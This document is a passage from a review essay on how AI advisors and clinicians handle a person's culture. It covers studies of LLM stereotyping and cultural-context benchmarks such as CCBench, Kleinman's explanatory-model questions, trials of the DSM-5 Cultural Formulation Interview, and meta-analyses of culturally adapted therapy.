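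A denial should not be treated as a lie, because the model writes its answer about race after it has written the recommendations and has no record of how it arrived at them. A doctor asked why she offered one patient less pain relief than another may not know either. But a colleague can watch the doctor treat both patients, while a chatbot user sees only one conversation. No single user could have found the shift from 12.5% to 15.9% by asking the model, because it became visible only when the researchers compared thousands of requests.

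### Stereotypes that outlast a correction

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether users can make up for a model's lack of information by saying who they are. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user gives an introduction and then asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. In some conversations, the user first states an age, gender, race or social class and then mentions things stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, a user who says he is a man might ask about clothing design.

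The researchers asked the models about the user and also examined the models' internal computations with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while reading a conversation to predict which group the model has associated with the user. When users who had not stated their race asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the assumption. After one such stereotypically Asian conversation, a user asked Llama 3.1 for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and the model wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

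Stating a group helped, but did not always outweigh the stereotype. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the group the user had named in only 24% to 39%. Gemma's written answers to indirect questions showed the same pattern for gender, with mentions of the wrong group rising by 8 to 26 percentage points. The other two models' written answers showed no consistent rise.

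The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the probe results are somewhat doubtful because the researchers trained the probes on short introductions but applied them to long conversations. In neutral conversations, the Gemma probe's guesses became more random as the conversation went on, and both the Gemma and Llama probes drifted toward classifying users as children. The models' written answers are better evidence of what a user would experience, and they showed a narrower effect.

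The researchers also tried to correct the model's assumptions, and it was apparently easier to replace a wrong assumption with a right one than to have the model make none. They added the probe's weights to the model's internal numbers to push it toward the group the user had named, which largely worked. When the user had named no group, they pushed it toward "no information" instead, but its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

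### Real conversations

All of this evidence comes from conversations that researchers wrote to contain strong cues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, suggests that the cues in ordinary conversations are much weaker. The researchers took more than 34,000 English conversations between real people and chatbots, along with what those people had reported about themselves. They added questions on salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to each conversation, and compared the answers that three models gave to different groups.

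The differences were small. Where the differences in recommended salary were statistically significant, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 a year and was $571 at most. On yes-or-no questions, no two groups differed by more than about 2.5 answers out of 50. The attributes closest to culture (region of birth or residence, religion and ethnicity) made the most difference, though still a small one. But recommended salaries could differ by $20,000 between two individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than anything about the user, so someone who had been chatting about job searches could get a different figure from someone who had been chatting about travel.

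The same paper tested whether a model can guess users' backgrounds. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the other three, made each guess from a single conversation. It scored 68 out of 100 on ethnicity, while always guessing the most common ethnicity would have scored 73. It also did slightly worse than this kind of baseline on religion, and did better only on gender and English proficiency.

This is somewhat reassuring about stereotyping. But a one-word yes can't include the festival story or the neighborhood description, where assumptions about culture are most likely to appear. A single conversation also reveals less than months of stored conversations. Advice that changes by thousands of dollars because of an earlier chat about travel is unfair to the user even if it treats every ethnic group alike.

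The cue used to convey a user's identity also affects a model's answers. Weeber and colleagues conveyed age, gender or race to seven models in six ways and collected more than 10 million responses. In their opening example, Gemma 3 answered "yes" to a yes-or-no health question when the prompt contained no information about the user. When the prompt stated the user's gender in the form "The user is...", only non-binary users got a yes. When it gave a name instead, only users with men's names did. When it included an earlier conversation, users of every gender did. A researcher who had tried only one of these cues would have reported bias against women and men, bias against women, or no bias, respectively. Across the study, explicit statements produced the largest differences between groups, but people seldom make such statements to a chatbot. The largest differences reported in this literature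 therefore probably overstate what happens to a typical user.

### Knowing the user's culture and not using it

The opposite error is easier to measure when the right answer is the same for everyone in a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests for it using units of measurement. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French retailer, and later asks about the temperature shown in a picture. The model should answer this user in Celsius and an American user in Fahrenheit.

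After one such cue, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. They chose the right unit much less often, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Instructing the models to work out the background before answering nearly closed the gap for the larger ones. The models tested included recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4.

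Miao and colleagues planted shops and phone-number formats that point to one country, which may explain why models named the country successfully while Kimi guessed ethnicity and religion poorly. Many real conversations contain no clear cue. When there is one, models seem to recognize it very well but often fail to act on it.

An explicit guessing step improved the units, so a developer might want to build one into an advisor. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) does this. One prompt has a model note the speaker's communication style and "social tendencies", such as collectivism or awareness of hierarchy. A second has it turn those notes into a ranked list of the speaker's most likely countries or regions of origin. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which has one model supply cultural knowledge to another, includes the opposite instruction: "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language."

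Guessing a user's culture makes sense for choosing units of measurement. Practically everyone in France uses Celsius, and a reader who gets the wrong scale will notice and ask again. Guessing customs is riskier because members of a group vary so much in whether they follow them, and a wrong assumption about someone's family may pass unnoticed. Inferring a country from a user's behavior is also unnecessary. If a user has been indirect, the advisor already knows that she is indirect. Concluding that she is probably from a certain country adds no evidence about her, and it could lead the advisor to attribute that country's other customs to her.

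### CCBench: a test of both errors

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both errors in health advice. They simulated 60 people, ten from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and had each one ask five models the same 52 questions from online health forums.

The norms are behaviors expected within a group, which any member may follow, reject or ignore. They come from health profiles by Mosaica, a collection of cultural information, and resemble the lists in the Pearson nursing textbook. One Afghan norm, for example, is that the person "adopts a stoic demeanor and downplays emotional pain". Unlike in those lists, however, no simulated person follows every norm. The researchers tied each norm to one or more values and randomly decided, with even odds, whether each person holds each value. The norm of hesitating to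 question an authority depends on respect for hierarchy and on politeness. An Afghan persona who holds both values follows the norm, one who holds neither avoids it, and one who holds only one is neutral. Personas therefore follow a two-value norm like this a quarter of the time, avoid it a quarter of the time and are neutral half the time. Real people's values are not assigned at random, but the design keeps a model from scoring well by treating every Afghan alike.

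GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations for each persona, three of them about health or lifestyle. The researchers removed direct statements such as "I am from" followed by a country's name, but kept indirect cues, such as the greeting "Namaste" or a remark about eating halal food. Some norms show only in how the persona talks, such as saying "yes" to mean "I'm listening". The model being tested reads these conversations and answers a health question. For each norm the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 had written a recommendation for how the answer should take it into account, and it also graded whether the answer did so. Norms the persona is neutral about don't count toward the grade.

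The Follow Rate, F, is the share of recommendations met for norms the persona follows. The Avoid Rate, A, is the same share for norms the persona avoids. Their harmonic mean, 2FA/(F+A), is the Cultural Competence Score. For GPT-5.2 with the conversation history, F was 0.065 and A was 0.517, so the score was about 0.115. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so even a perfect Avoid Rate would have raised the score only to 0.122.

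The table gives both rates for each model when it saw only the question, when it also saw the history, and when the prompt stated the persona's norms outright. (The paper's description of its experiments names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fifth model, but its results are for DeepSeek-R1.)

| Model | F, question only | F, history | F, norms stated | A, question only | A, history | A, norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
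| GPT-5.2 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.222 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.267 | 0.382 | 0.453 | 0.394 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.237 | 0.382 | 0.460 | 0.277 |
| Llama 90B | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.397 | 0.379 | 0.255 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.286 | 0.437 | 0.009 |

Qwen's collapse in the last setting is probably a technical failure, since with extra context it often produced long reasoning and no answer. Stating the norms raised the other models' F scores a great deal, but they were still low, at 0.309 for GPT-5.2 and 0.318 for Gemini.

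The Avoid Rate is hard to accept as a measure of "stereotype resistance", as Varadarajan and colleagues call it, because GPT-5.2 scored 0.473 when it had only the question and knew nothing about the user. A bare question about a rash contains no stereotype to resist. If a persona doesn't fast during Ramadan, an ordinary answer that never mentions Ramadan will usually satisfy the checklist. Adding the history raised the score by only 0.044. The researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that models appear to resist stereotypes mainly because their default output has few cultural markers. The same doubt applies to their headline finding that the best models respond appropriately 20% to 30% of the time. Across all norms, GPT-5.2 met 28.7% of recommendations with the history and 24.8% without it.

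The last column may show something closer to stereotyping. When the prompt listed the norms and said which ones the persona avoided, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama did worse on the avoided norms than when they had no information. The paper doesn't examine why, but the models may have treated every listed norm as something to bring up, including those the persona avoided. A cleaner test would give a model a reason to stereotype and then check whether it does. *Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer to this. Its prompts state a person's country, a cultural expectation and the person's own preference, and the model must choose whether to follow the expectation or allow the preference.

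The low Follow Rates look more worrying, but they are only partly evidence that models ignore nearly everything users show them. Even when the prompt said plainly what the persona wanted, GPT-5.2 met fewer than a quarter of the recommendations. But the checklist also covers a lot. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 had judged relevant to more than 90% of the norms, and the average Chinese persona follows about eight. These could include avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them, preferring warm food during illness and being reluctant to donate organs. A sensible doctor would not address all of these when answering one question about a headache. Other norms concern a female-sounding voice or how much clothing to remove in a physical examination, which a written answer can address only by advising the user about someone else's behavior. Nobody had human clinicians answer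 the same questions, so it's unclear what a good score would be.

The grading is another weakness. On 50 responses that two people also graded, GPT-5.2 agreed with one person 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two people agreed with each other 74% of the time. With so few responses, the 64% figure could easily be off by 13 points either way. The grading prompt also includes instructions to fail partial accommodations and to lean toward failing unclear ones.

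That matters a good deal for a number as small as 0.065. If the grader and a human disagreed on 36% of the norms that personas follow, as they did in the sample as a whole, the human must have passed GPT-5.2 on at least 29.5% of these norms. The grader passed it on only 6.5%, so at most 6.5 points of the disagreement could be cases that the grader passed and the human failed. The Follow Rate would be more reliable if the disagreements were concentrated among the avoided norms, but the paper doesn't break them down. The printed scores also don't always match the rates. For GPT-5.2 with the question alone, the table gives a score of 0.036, but the formula gives 0.065, so the history helped less than the scores suggest.

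CCBench would probably penalize an advisor that asked before advising, because each test is a single reply and the persona never gets to answer. In one example from the grading prompt, a patient fasts for Ramadan and the recommendation is to move the medication to after sunset. A reply telling the patient to take it after the evening meal passes, even though it doesn't mention fasting. A reply that only asked "Do you fast at any time of the year?" would most likely fail under the grader's instructions, because it doesn't move the medication. "If you fast, take it after sunset" would be more likely to pass.

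If a persona has already mentioned fasting, it is fair to fail an advisor for asking about it, because the question would show that the advisor had not been paying attention. It is less fair when the cue is the user's style. If a user has said "yes" to everything, an advisor can't tell from the history whether she agrees or is only being polite. One of the Māori norms describes a person who needs the advisor to "actively check for understanding", so an advisor that asked a question could pass in that case.

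## Asking people about their culture instead of assuming it

To learn about a patient's culture, clinicians have settled on questions that are mostly about the illness and the patient's life, and culture comes up in the answers if it matters. Asking "What is your culture?" works poorly because few people have ever had to describe their own. The bus driver whose son had HIV would probably not have mentioned his night shifts in reply.

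### Kleinman's questions and the six steps

The best-known questions come from Arthur Kleinman, who used the term "explanatory model" for a person's own account of what an illness is, what caused it and what should be done. His interview starts with what the patient calls the problem and thinks caused it. It then covers how serious the problem is, what course the patient expects it to take, what it does inside the body, and how it affects body and mind. It ends with what the patient fears most about the illness and about the treatment. None of the questions mentions ethnicity. Kleinman and Benson point out that the clinician asks what "you" call this problem, not what Mexicans call it.

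Even the first question, what the patient calls the problem, can affect whether they stay in treatment. Kleinman and Benson describe Miss Lin, a 24-year-old graduate student from Beijing who developed palpitations, dizziness and headaches in the United States. A psychiatrist diagnosed a mixed depressive and anxiety disorder, and she improved over six weeks of drugs and therapy. Then she dropped out and refused all further contact. One of her cousins was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she could not think of herself as having a mental disorder. She told an anthropologist that people in China would call her condition neurasthenia or a stress-related condition, and her clinicians got back in touch with her using that label. If they had asked at the start, they might have kept her. They could not have worked this out from her nationality,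 since many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression.

Kleinman and Benson put these questions inside a longer interview that they call a "mini-ethnography". (Ethnography is the anthropologist's method of describing life in a particular place from the point of view of the people who live there.) It has six steps:

1. Ask about the patient's ethnic identity and whether it is an important part of how they see themselves.
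2. Find out what the patient and family stand to lose, which could be a relationship, money, a religious commitment or life itself.
3. Reconstruct the story of the illness, using the questions about the explanatory model.
4. Go through the stresses and supports in the patient's life, such as family tensions, work and money, and list what might help with each.
5. Consider how culture affects the relationship between clinician and patient, including the culture of medicine, with its own biases and its taste for technology.
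6. Ask whether this attention to culture is actually helping the patient, and whether it is doing any harm.

The last two steps are questions more for the clinician than for the patient. Step 4 would have revealed the bus driver's shifts, as Kleinman and Benson say.

For clinicians who have no time for six steps, Kleinman and Benson reduce the method to asking what matters most to the patient in the illness and its treatment. Clinicians who ask only this will learn less. The bus driver might well have said that his son's health mattered most, which would not have told his doctors why he missed appointments. Kleinman and Benson complain that nobody has properly tested cultural competence, but they too rely on cases to support their method.

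### The Cultural Formulation Interview

Psychiatrists have tested a closely related method, the Cultural Formulation Interview, much more. The fourth edition of DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, outlined the cultural matters a clinician should cover, and Kleinman and Benson wrote their six steps as a revision of that outline. The outline didn't include any questions, so clinicians had to improvise them. DSM-5, published in 2013, added the interview to provide them.

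The interview has 16 questions in four parts. The first part covers how the patient defines the problem. The second covers what they think caused it, the stresses and supports around them, and their background or identity. The third covers how they have coped and where they have looked for help, and the fourth covers the help they want now and any worries about their relationship with the clinician. The interview also has a version for relatives and friends, and 12 supplementary modules. According to the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, it takes about 20 minutes, and clinicians need about an hour of training.

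Before publication, 75 clinicians tried a 14-question draft of the interview with 318 patients at 11 sites in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. Both groups then rated it on a scale from −2 to +2. Patients' average ratings for feasibility, acceptability and usefulness all fell between 1.26 and 1.33. Clinicians' average ratings were 0.98 for acceptability and 0.93 for usefulness, but 0.75 for feasibility. They complained that the questions were jumbled and took too long. The interview took 26 minutes the first time a clinician used it and about 22 minutes after that.

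The patients' scores are less reassuring than they look. The researchers left out ratings of two statements, that the questions "were too personal" and that the interview took more time than patients wanted. Answers to these didn't fit with answers to the others, perhaps because people misread negatively worded items. There may have been good statistical reasons for leaving them out, but these items most directly measured the burden on the patient. The trial also had no comparison group, and it required patients to speak the clinician's language, so it provides little evidence about people who need an interpreter. In a later Swedish evaluation, *Patients' and clinicians' experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020), patients also rated the interview highly, at 8.3 out of 10, but only half of them responded.

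### Does the interview change anything?

People may like the interview without benefiting from it, and only a few researchers have run controlled trials. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, compared the usual assessment at a psychiatric clinic in a Stockholm suburb with the same assessment plus the interview. They expected the interview to uncover more depression and anxiety and to leave fewer patients without a definite diagnosis. The table shows the share of patients with each outcome.

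| Outcome | With the interview (134 patients) | Usual assessment (122 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Anxiety disorder | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| More than one diagnosis | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| No definite diagnosis yet | 26.9% | 23.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among patients whose first language was not Swedish, clinicians diagnosed depression in 42% of those who had the interview and 26% of those who did not, but chance could explain that gap too. The only significant result was among native Swedish speakers, who were less likely to receive several diagnoses if they had the interview. This result, one of twelve comparisons, was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

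Different clinicians worked in the two arms, which could explain some of the differences in results. A bigger problem is that nobody checked which diagnoses were right. More diagnoses of depression are an improvement only if the extra patients were depressed, and the two groups scored about the same on a standard depression questionnaire. *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) summarizes this trial as showing that the interview "enhanced psychiatric diagnostics", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

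In Belgium, the interview seemed to shift diagnoses in the opposite direction. Claus, Sabbe and colleagues (2025), in *A different lens on diagnosis*, had a panel diagnose 63 young asylum seekers from standard clinical information, then reconsider after hearing the interview answers. Diagnoses of depression fell from 28 to 10 and psychotic disorders from six to none, and most of these patients received a diagnosis related to trauma or stress instead. The number of people found to have no disorder rose from one to eight. About a quarter of the patients moved to a different diagnostic category.

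These could be real corrections. A young man who has lost his family and is waiting to hear whether he will be deported may be grieving, and it's hard to tell grief from depression with a symptom checklist. But there was no control group, and the panel, which included a specialist in cultural psychiatry, had been asked to look again. The patients also had three interviews of an hour and a half each, two of them mainly on the cultural questions and their supplements. Hours of ordinary conversation about their lives might have changed the panel's mind just as much.

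The most encouraging trial was in Florida, with 89 families being trained to handle a young child's behavior problems. Svamo and colleagues report that families who had the interview attended more, felt better understood and had better treatment outcomes than those who had only the standard assessment. The interviewed families also had a longer first conversation with the therapist, which may account for some of the difference.

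Dutch researchers planned a trial to test whether the interview improves the working alliance, and Brand, Groen and colleagues (2024) described the design in *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance*. Clinicians at four centers were to use the questions with half of their migrant patients and avoid them with the other half. The comparison was slightly odd, because a clinician told to avoid asking what a patient thinks caused the problem is giving less than ordinary care. The trial could not recruit the 164 participants it needed. Brand, Groen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Recruitment issues in a multicenter randomized controlled trial*, which gives no result for the alliance. Months of advertising for someone to run the study brought one applicant, one center's board withdrew its approval, and managers worried about clinicians' unpaid time.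 Clinicians also had long waiting lists and few new patients to enroll.

A Swedish study of the interview with parents of children in primary care also failed. *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment* (Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study stopped early after recruiting, in 18 months, 57 of the 248 participants it needed. Neither failure is evidence against the interview's questions, but both suggest that adding anything to a busy clinic's routine is hard.

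### Remarks that invite a question

Most chances to ask about culture come up outside any set interview. Davis and colleagues call moments in therapy "cultural opportunities" when a client's beliefs, values or other parts of their cultural identity come up and the therapist could explore them. In their example, a white woman in her thirties who has been depressed for four months mentions that she was born and raised in Tennessee by a single mother. The therapist could ask what growing up in Tennessee means to her, or how being raised by a single mother shaped her views of family and of women's roles. Some of these questions will lead nowhere, and if she can't sleep, she may want to talk about that first. But she brought up Tennessee herself, so a question about it is less likely to make her feel singled out than a question from a form.

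The main evidence that missing such moments matters is a study of 247 clients of 50 therapists at a university counseling center. Clients who thought their therapist had missed more opportunities also reported less improvement, though the link was weaker for therapists whose clients rated them as culturally humble. Clients rated both the missed opportunities and their own improvement in retrospect. Someone whose therapy went badly may remember more missed opportunities as a result, so the study can't show that missed opportunities caused the worse outcomes.

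Therapists sometimes don't ask about a client's culture because they fear the answer. Davis and colleagues imagine the woman from Tennessee seeing a Latina lesbian therapist, who avoids asking about religion because she fears what the client might say about gay people. They suggest that a therapist in this position discuss her fear with a supervisor.

Clinicians can also hear the remark without recognizing that it concerns culture. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) reviewed ten papers on what clinicians in nine countries thought of the DSM-5 interview. When patients talked about family obligations and money, many clinicians listened carefully but treated this as personal information rather than cultural. American clinicians in the field trial doubted that family relationships counted as culture. Deshmukh and colleagues think this is the main reason clinicians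 get so little use out of the interview, and they want training to teach a broader idea of culture.

That may be the wrong remedy. If culture includes a patient's pay, family and job, then nearly everything is culture and the word doesn't help a clinician decide what to do. The bus driver's doctors needed to know about his night shifts, whether or not they counted as cultural. The review's more serious finding is that even clinicians who recognized an answer as cultural were often unsure how to use it in planning treatment.

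### Where asking fails

The Parnassia Psychiatric Institute, a large Dutch mental health organization, added the Cultural Formulation Interview to its standard intake form and offered an online course on it. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) found that clinicians used the interview in only 13.2% of intakes. The training was voluntary, and many clinicians didn't know the interview existed. Some who did use it found its 16 questions overwhelming and turned them into a checklist, which damaged the rapport the interview was supposed to build. Asking fewer questions is a better way to save time than the usual suggestion, that the interview gets quicker with practice. Some researchers have proposed a short version for clinics and emergencies. Clinicians seem willing to spend time on the interview when they can see its benefit.

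Attention to culture can make patients feel singled out. Kleinman and Benson thought this was perhaps its most serious side effect, because patients can find it intrusive and even stigmatizing. In the studies that Deshmukh and colleagues reviewed, Danish clinicians were embarrassed to ask about cultural identity. "Culture" can be a polite word for race in Denmark, and they feared the question would make patients feel foreign from the outset. Swedish clinicians were much more comfortable asking, because they could put the same questions to everyone, immigrant or not.

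Asking everyone avoids singling people out, but it doesn't make the question easier to understand. Patients in several countries had trouble with the questions on identity, and Swedish researchers have suggested rewording them for native Swedes as well. This is a reason to doubt that Kleinman and Benson's steps should begin with ethnic identity. If a clinician began by asking what the patient stands to lose, ethnicity would come up soon enough if it mattered.

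Explaining her culture to a therapist is work for a patient, who may also be paying for the session. In *Examining recovery and mental health service satisfaction among young immigrant Muslim women*, a study in Quebec, one participant found it harder to explain some feelings to a therapist of another culture and religion. A 27-year-old Syrian immigrant on a waiting list was already certain that her therapist would not understand much of what she was going through. She said she would have to pay if she wanted someone with the same background.

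Some clinicians in Denmark and Sweden saw the same exchange more favorably, reporting that patients gained some power in the conversation when they could share what they knew about their religion or country of origin. Both accounts could be true, since patients can enjoy being the expert on a subject they want to discuss and still tire of explaining Ramadan repeatedly. Knowledge about groups helps here because a therapist who has already read about Muslim family life can skip the introductory questions and ask a Muslim patient about her own parents.

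**What people can or will say.** American clinicians found the more abstract questions hard to use with patients with psychosis or cognitive impairments. The question about the relationship with the clinician is hard to answer frankly, because a polite patient won't tell a doctor to her face that he finds her difficult to talk to. Clinicians in India wondered whether they needed to win a patient's trust before raising anything sensitive. In the Dutch trial, some migrants were suspicious about what researchers and clinicians were telling each other. In the Belgian study, one adult withdrew because the questions were so personal, and three minors left because there were too many, even though the researchers paid 15 euros per interview. Asking relatives or coming back to a question later can help, but a patient waiting for a decision on asylum may have good reasons to say little to anyone who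 takes notes.

**Using the answer to end the conversation.** Kleinman and Benson had often seen clinicians treat a patient's explanatory model like a blood pressure reading, to be measured, written down and finished with. A clinician who has recorded "believes illness is caused by stress" may feel that she has dealt with culture. Kleinman and Benson wanted the answer to start a discussion that considers the patient's explanation alongside the doctor's. The six teenagers in a Norwegian psychiatric unit whom Svamo and colleagues studied likewise expected staff to understand their stories, share them with one another and use them in planning treatment. A clinic that asks and then carries on as before could well leave such patients more disappointed than if it had never asked.

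### When an AI advisor should ask

When an AI advisor asks a question, almost all the burden falls on the user. A chatbot keeps no other patients waiting and has no embarrassment to overcome in asking about religion. But the user has to type the answer, and can close the window much more easily than a patient can walk out of a clinic. Most users would leave if a sixteen-question interview came before any advice. An advisor can usually ask one or two questions at most, so it should ask only when the answer could change its advice.

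In the invented example of patients who may want relatives in the room, the doctor avoids 30 more errors per hundred patients in group A, and 20 more in group B, by asking one question than by going by the group's more common preference. She avoids 36 more by asking than by going by a name that usually belongs to group A.

When nine in ten people answer truthfully, as in that example, one question can change an advisor's decision only if its estimate beforehand is between 10% and 90%. A French user's preference for Celsius is outside that range, so an advisor should just use Celsius. Few family customs are that close to universal. But that range applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a wrong guess could do serious harm, it's worth asking even when the guess is 95% certain, and asking again if the answer is surprising.

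The Danish clinicians' experience suggests asking about the matter at hand rather than about identity. To decide when a user should take a pill, an advisor needs to know if there are hours when the user doesn't eat. The user's religion is a less reliable guide, since many Muslims don't fast and many other people do. The best time to ask is when the user mentions something that raises the question, as the woman from Tennessee did. If a user writes that her mother-in-law "won't allow" a treatment, an advisor has a good reason to ask who makes such decisions in her family.

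An advisor must also use the person's answer. CCBench and the tests with units of measurement suggest that models often fail to use the information they have about a person.

### One question, answered three ways

Suppose a woman writes that a hospital has told her, but not her father, that he has pancreatic cancer. She asks whether she should tell him, and mentions that the family comes from a country where, a model's training data suggests, relatives often keep such news from the patient.

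An advisor that relied on assumptions would base its advice on the country and help her keep the secret from her father, perhaps by suggesting ways to put off his questions. This would be bad advice if he is a retired engineer who reads his own test results. An advisor that ignored the country and told her that every patient has a right to know would also be assuming something about him, even though its answer looks neutral because it is the default.

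An advisor that asks might reply with only one question, whether her father has ever said how much he wants to know about his own health. This is better than asking about the family's culture because the father's wishes matter most and he is not in the conversation. The daughter may hold different views and report her own wishes as his, so it helps to ask what he has said. But she may not know. She may also be sitting in a hospital corridor with ten minutes before the doctor returns, and the advisor has given her only a question.

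An AI advisor could give a conditional answer without waiting for her to reply. It could tell her that if her father has said he would want to know, she should ask the doctor to explain the diagnosis to him, with her there if he would like that. If he has always left medical matters to the family, she should still check that this is what he wants now. If she doesn't know, she can find out without revealing anything by asking him whether, if a test ever showed something serious, he would want to hear the details himself or have the doctor talk to her. She should tell the doctor whatever she learns, since the doctor also has duties toward her father.

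This is the best first reply of the three. It gives her something to do whichever case applies, and it has her ask her father the question that the advisor can't. But the advisor has to know that some families keep a diagnosis from the patient, or it would have left out the second case.

Conditional answers get long quickly, though. One unknown with two possible values needs two branches, but three such unknowns need eight, which is too many for someone reading in a hospital corridor. If the advice also depended on whether the father was confused and whether he had to choose a treatment that week, the advisor would do better to cover the most likely cases briefly and then ask about the fact that matters most. The user would then have an answer even without replying, and could reply to get a better one.

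### Memory instead of asking

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could spare users from explaining themselves repeatedly. If a user has said that she fasts during Ramadan, an advisor that asks her again the next year wastes her time.

But a stored fact is also the kind of answer that Kleinman and Benson worried about, one that someone writes down and never revisits. People change their minds, and they want different things in different situations. A man who wanted his brothers to help him choose a surgeon may not want them to hear about his depression. The fact may not even be about the user, if he was asking for a neighbor. Patients can see a clinician taking notes, but a user may not know that a remark from last spring is affecting today's advice, and so can't correct it. Some users will also be as wary of stored answers as the migrants in the Dutch trial were.

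An advisor can avoid much of this by using its memory to ask a shorter question, such as "Last time you wanted your brothers involved. Is that true here as well?" The user can answer in one word and sees what the advisor has stored. What the system writes down also matters. The note "Wanted his brothers' help in choosing a surgeon, March" records something the man said about one decision, while "Comes from a traditional family" is a conclusion about him that an advisor could apply to almost anything a year later.

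## Fitting advice to a person's culture

Once an advisor has learned something about a person's culture, it has to decide what, if anything, to change in its advice. Cultural adaptation means changing the wording, content or delivery of treatment or advice to suit a cultural group or a person. Psychotherapists have tested adapted treatments in dozens of trials, most of which measured patients' symptoms. Research on adapted AI systems is newer and has mostly measured whether people like the answers.

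### Surface and deep changes

Suppose a clinic wants to give Chinese immigrants a leaflet on depression written for white Americans. The clinic could make surface changes, such as translating the text, changing the names in the examples and putting a Chinese doctor on the cover. The leaflet would still say that readers have a mood disorder, that the goal is to feel better about themselves, and that treatment is a private matter between them and a therapist. Deep changes would alter those ideas too. The clinic might describe the problem as exhaustion brought on by strain, make a return to work and family duties the goal, and explain what relatives can do to help.

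*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential 1995 list of eight things a therapist can adapt: language, people, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. Critics call this approach "top-down" because it starts with a treatment made for one group and modifies it for another. A "bottom-up" treatment starts from the new group's own concerns. It might deal with discrimination, which a translated manual could leave out.

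Surface and deep changes can be hard to tell apart. Clinicians changed only the name of the condition of Miss Lin, the student from Beijing, to neurasthenia or a stress-related condition, but that name determined whether she had to think of herself as mentally ill. "Stress-related" was a reasonable description, since her symptoms included breathlessness and fatigue that a thorough medical examination couldn't explain. She was treated with antidepressants and cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and nothing in the published case suggests that either needed to change. Kleinman and Benson warn that a doctor too attached to official diagnoses might refuse to use a patient's term. They also call the case unsettled and don't report whether she recovered.

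### Does adapted therapy work better?

The newest meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026), pools the results of 16 randomized trials with 4,787 participants. It covers only adapted CBT. The table gives the improvement over the comparison group in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores normally vary. An improvement of 0.5 means the average patient in the adapted treatment does better than about 69% of the comparison group.

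| Outcome | Trials | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10 | 0.86 | 0.07 to 1.66 |
| Depression | 14 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 1.23 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 8 | 0.66 | −0.61 to 1.94 |
| Stress or distress | 5 | 1.49 | −0.15 to 3.13 |
| Bodily symptoms | 3 | 0.89 | 0.16 to 1.61 |
| Emotion regulation | 4 | 1.50 | 0.72 to 2.28 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so chance could explain those results. Depression is one of the three, although the paper's discussion lists it among the "strongest and most consistent effects". The result for emotion regulation fell to 0.92 and was no longer significant after a correction for small trials that may have gone unpublished. Six trials also measured quality of life and found no clear effect.

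The trials' results varied widely. If the true effects on anxiety follow a bell curve with the spread that Wakif and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of adapted programs would leave patients more anxious than the comparison group. The researchers advise treating the averages as descriptions of very mixed results. Their search for trials ended in October 2022, and they had to drop 21 of the 37 eligible studies because of faulty or incomplete statistics.

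A larger problem is the trials' choice of comparison groups. Seven trials compared adapted CBT with usual care, five with a waiting list, and only four with another active treatment, such as muscle relaxation, befriending or standard CBT. CBT generally works, so an adapted version should beat a waiting list even if the adaptation contributed nothing. *Cultural Adaptation in Physical Therapy* (2026), a review that found only five experiments among 37 articles, set aside one of the five for this reason.

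Hall and colleagues pooled 78 studies of culturally adapted treatments, with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. Adapted treatments beat the alternatives, taken together, by 0.67 standard deviations, and they beat unadapted versions of the same treatment by 0.52. The second figure is the best available estimate of what adaptation adds. It is fairly large, since the average patient in the adapted version would do better than about 70% of patients in the standard one. The benefits were larger for people who were already ill (0.76) than in prevention programs (0.25).

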